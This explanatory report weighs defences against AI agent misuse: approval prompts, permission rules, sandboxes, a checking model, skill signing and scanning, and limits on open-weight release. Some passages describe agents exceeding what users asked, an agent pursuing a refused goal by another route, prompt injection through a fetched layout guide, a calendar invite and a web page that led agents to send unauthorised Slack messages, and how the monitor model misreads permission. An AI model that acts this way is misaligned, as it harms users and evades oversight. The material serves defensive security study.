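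*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, doing much better than Anthropic's testers. Either of two differences might explain this: the prompts described each action in plain language, and unwanted actions were frequent.

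Yan also had some participants write rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. Letting users write their own rules therefore doesn't help much if they leave the decisions until the assistant asks.

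Many real prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a set-up script. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The evidence supports the objection that too many prompts drive people to turn off protections. In the same study, 80 of 290 user reports involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In both cases, people loosened the settings of a tool they already had. Whether restrictions also drive people to less restricted tools is less clear, but it is plausible, since OpenClaw grew after its worst flaws became public.

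A sandbox can reduce approval prompts, because the agent doesn't need permission for actions that stay inside it. Anthropic says its sandbox cut prompts by 84% in internal use, so a session with 50 prompts would have had eight. Even with so few prompts, users would catch only about one dangerous command in six if they behaved as the testers did early in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another approach, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently read plans more closely, although most of the rejected plans may have been rejected for reasons unrelated to security.

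Claude Code now uses a second model to judge most risky actions in place of the user. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic published these results in support of its own product, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

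Refusing one action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal in another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### Signatures, identities and pinned versions

An agent can check that a skill is unaltered every time it loads the skill, not only at installation. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes comparing the skill with a permanent registry record that also lists its permissions. Someone who took over an abandoned GitHub account then could not replace the skill's files unnoticed. *ClawdPwned*, an audit that judged 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills likely to be malicious, also recommends integrity checks.

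Signing doesn't have to restrict who may publish, because anyone can create a signing key. Identity checks do restrict it, and how much depends on what they require. Most developers can prove they control an online account, but a banned attacker can open another. Identity documents, which Google now requires from Android developers, make a ban harder to evade but also exclude people who can't or won't provide them. Requiring documents might help a lot on ClawHub, where a few accounts published most of the malicious skills.

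Pinning a skill to one reviewed version stops an author from winning users' trust with a harmless skill and then replacing it with a malicious one. But it also delays urgent fixes. If review takes two days, users remain exposed for two more days.

### Scanning a skill together with its neighbours

Most scanners examine one skill at a time. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) presents one that also checks a new skill against those the user already has. Fixed rules and a language model first flag everything that might be a problem. A model then rechecks each one and has to quote the lines that support it. In one test, the recheck cut the share of harmless skills that were flagged from 33.5% to 4.6%.

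| Test | Problem skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillTrustBench, all 5,520 skills | 95.05% | 7.06% |
| SkillTrustBench, 556 skills used to compare scanners | 95.90% | 4.22% |
| MalSkillBench, sample of 1,000 skills | 91.0% | 1.2% |

On the 556 skills, a rival scanner called SkillSieve flagged 0.60% of the harmless ones but found only 55.38% of the problems. The new scanner's results are strong, but malicious skills are so rare that most of its warnings could still be false. If 0.3% of a registry were malicious, as ClawScan's verdicts suggested in May, about one warning in five would be correct at the MalSkillBench rates, and about one in 25 at the rates for all of SkillTrustBench.

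The researchers also scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. The scanner reported 59 problems, and three independent analysts confirmed 53 of them. None of the affected skills was malicious, and the analysts rated 41 of the confirmed problems as low severity. In a set of 52 skills that the analysts read in full, the scanner found eight of the nine problems.

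The fixed rules took a median of 0.04 seconds to scan each skill. The language model's first review took 5.3 seconds, or up to 22.6 seconds for 95% of skills. Rechecking all the suspicions took less than an hour in total. The models processed about 6,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per skill and generated about 450, which would cost less than a cent at assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. However, the language model skipped 34 skills because their instructions were too long. An attacker could pad a skill to avoid this review, so a registry would have to reject oversized skills or review them some other way.

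The scanner adds most when it checks combinations of skills. In a test with 1,325 sets of skills, it flagged 665 of the 668 risky sets and only nine of the 657 safe ones. Among the GitHub skills, it found two dangerous pairs, although it had reported nothing wrong with any of the four skills individually. In one pair, the first skill searched the user's old conversations with the agent and the second posted messages to Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in a web page that the agent had read in an earlier session. When the agent later retrieved that conversation, it obeyed the instruction and sent an unauthorised message in 7 of 12 runs with GLM-5 and 2 of 12 with GPT-5.2-Codex.

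The scanner also suggests repairs. For the Slack pair, it recommended a different Slack skill with its own permission setting, so that the user could require approval for messages without approving every other command. The suggested repairs blocked the attack in every trial for 47 of the 55 confirmed problems and partly worked for six. The researchers could not test the other two.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* takes a stricter approach to combining skills. When several are loaded, the agent automatically gets only the permissions they all share and needs the user's approval for anything else. If a calendar skill may use the internet and a notes skill may read files, an agent with both loaded must ask before doing either. This blocks many dangerous combinations, but it would also produce many prompts, which users may stop reading.

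Gandhi and colleagues propose a common skill marketplace run by a neutral organisation. It would scan every published version from all participating repositories by the same criteria and show the results next to users' ratings. Each registry now checks only its own catalogue, and skills outside the catalogues go unchecked. A marketplace that only displayed results would leave publishing open to everyone. But if popular agents blocked the installation of flagged skills, its operator would become a gatekeeper, and honest authors would need a way to appeal against false alarms. The researchers plan to release the scanner but have not yet measured how well it resists deliberate evasion.

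### A calendar skill with changing instructions

Suppose a skill reads an online calendar each morning and writes a summary. Its instructions tell the agent to fetch the latest layout guide from the author's website first. For three weeks the guide is about headings and fonts. Then the author replaces it with instructions to steal an SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The attack has four steps:

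1. The user installs the skill.
2. The agent fetches the new guide.
3. The agent reads the key.
4. The agent sends the key to the attacker.

| Control | Where it stops the attack, if it works as designed | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned version | Nowhere, because the skill's own files never change | Changes to the skill |
| Publisher identity check | Nowhere, but it helps to keep the author out afterwards | Who may publish |
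| Scan before installation | Step 1, if it flags the order to follow a web page | What users are likely to install |
| Enforced permission list | Step 2 if it allows only the calendar service, or step 3 if it allows no other files | What the skill may do |
| Sandbox | Step 2 if it allows only the calendar service, or step 3 if the key is outside it | What the skill can reach |
| Withheld secrets | Step 3, because the agent has no key to read | What the skill can reach |
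| Confirmation | Step 3 or 4, if the user or a checking model refuses | Single actions |
| Combination check | Step 1, but only if the attack would need another installed skill, such as one that sends email | Sets of skills |

The scanner might catch an instruction to follow a web page, but it can't check what the page will contain in three weeks. The one problem it missed in the 52 skills was similar. A program that manages skills fetched text during installation, and that text became standing instructions for later sessions.

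If a skill's permission list allows fetching pages but forbids uploads, the agent can still send out stolen data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches. Limiting the skill to named sites is safer.

A different version of the attack would get past most of these controls. Suppose an attacker who wants to know about the user's meetings sends an ordinary invitation with hidden instructions in its description. The agent reads them in the calendar and adds the attacker as a guest to every meeting. It contacts no unusual site, needs no secret and uses only permissions that a calendar skill might reasonably have. The best remaining defence is to require approval before the agent invites anyone new. These requests would be rare and easy to understand, so users would be more likely to read them than frequent requests to run commands.

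### Restrictions on open weights

Sandboxes and permission lists don't protect third parties from someone who runs an open-weight model, because that person controls the settings. The developer has to build any lasting restriction into the weights, or decide before release who should have them.

Refusal training leaves a model's abilities intact. A developer can instead filter dangerous documents out of the training data, so the model never learns from them. An attacker would then have to find the missing material and train the model on it. Tamper resistance is an attempt to make that retraining fail too, by shaping the weights so that the model learns dangerous material poorly.

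Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking. Much of the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous is in specialised papers and laboratory methods, which most users of a general assistant never need. Hacking relies on ordinary programming skill, and the understanding that lets a model repair a flaw also helps it exploit one, so removing that understanding would make the model a worse programmer.

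Even in biology, an attacker could paste a missing paper into the conversation or let an agent look it up. Vaccine researchers would also lose some legitimate help. Anthropic found that a model can become more dangerous in biology by copying answers that hardly mention the subject, which also suggests that general reasoning can make up for some of the missing knowledge. Özcan and colleagues still want developers to invest more in unlearning and tamper resistance.

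They also propose tiers of release conditions, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the most dangerous fields, only verified users with an approved purpose might get the weights. The safety of a release would also depend on defences elsewhere, such as whether companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. A developer might therefore hold a model back one year and release it the next. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 were steps in this direction, but each company set its own conditions.

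Giving weights only to verified users is still risky, because a single leak makes them public for good. If 100 organisations held the weights and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A staged public release doesn't require keeping the weights secret forever, but how much it helps depends on what defenders do before the final stage.

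### Vetted access to closed models

Closed providers can offer dangerous abilities to selected people without sharing the weights. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for defenders allow more access than blocking everyone would, but they still restrict who may take part.

Even after a provider checks an applicant's identity, someone else may later use the account. Attackers already use stolen keys and resold accounts to reach ordinary models, and a vetted customer's key would be more valuable to them because it would have fewer restrictions. Providers can reduce the danger by limiting each key to the customer's own network and to the kinds of work the provider approved. They can also cut off a leaked account once they notice the leak, though they can't take back what the attacker has already learned from the model.
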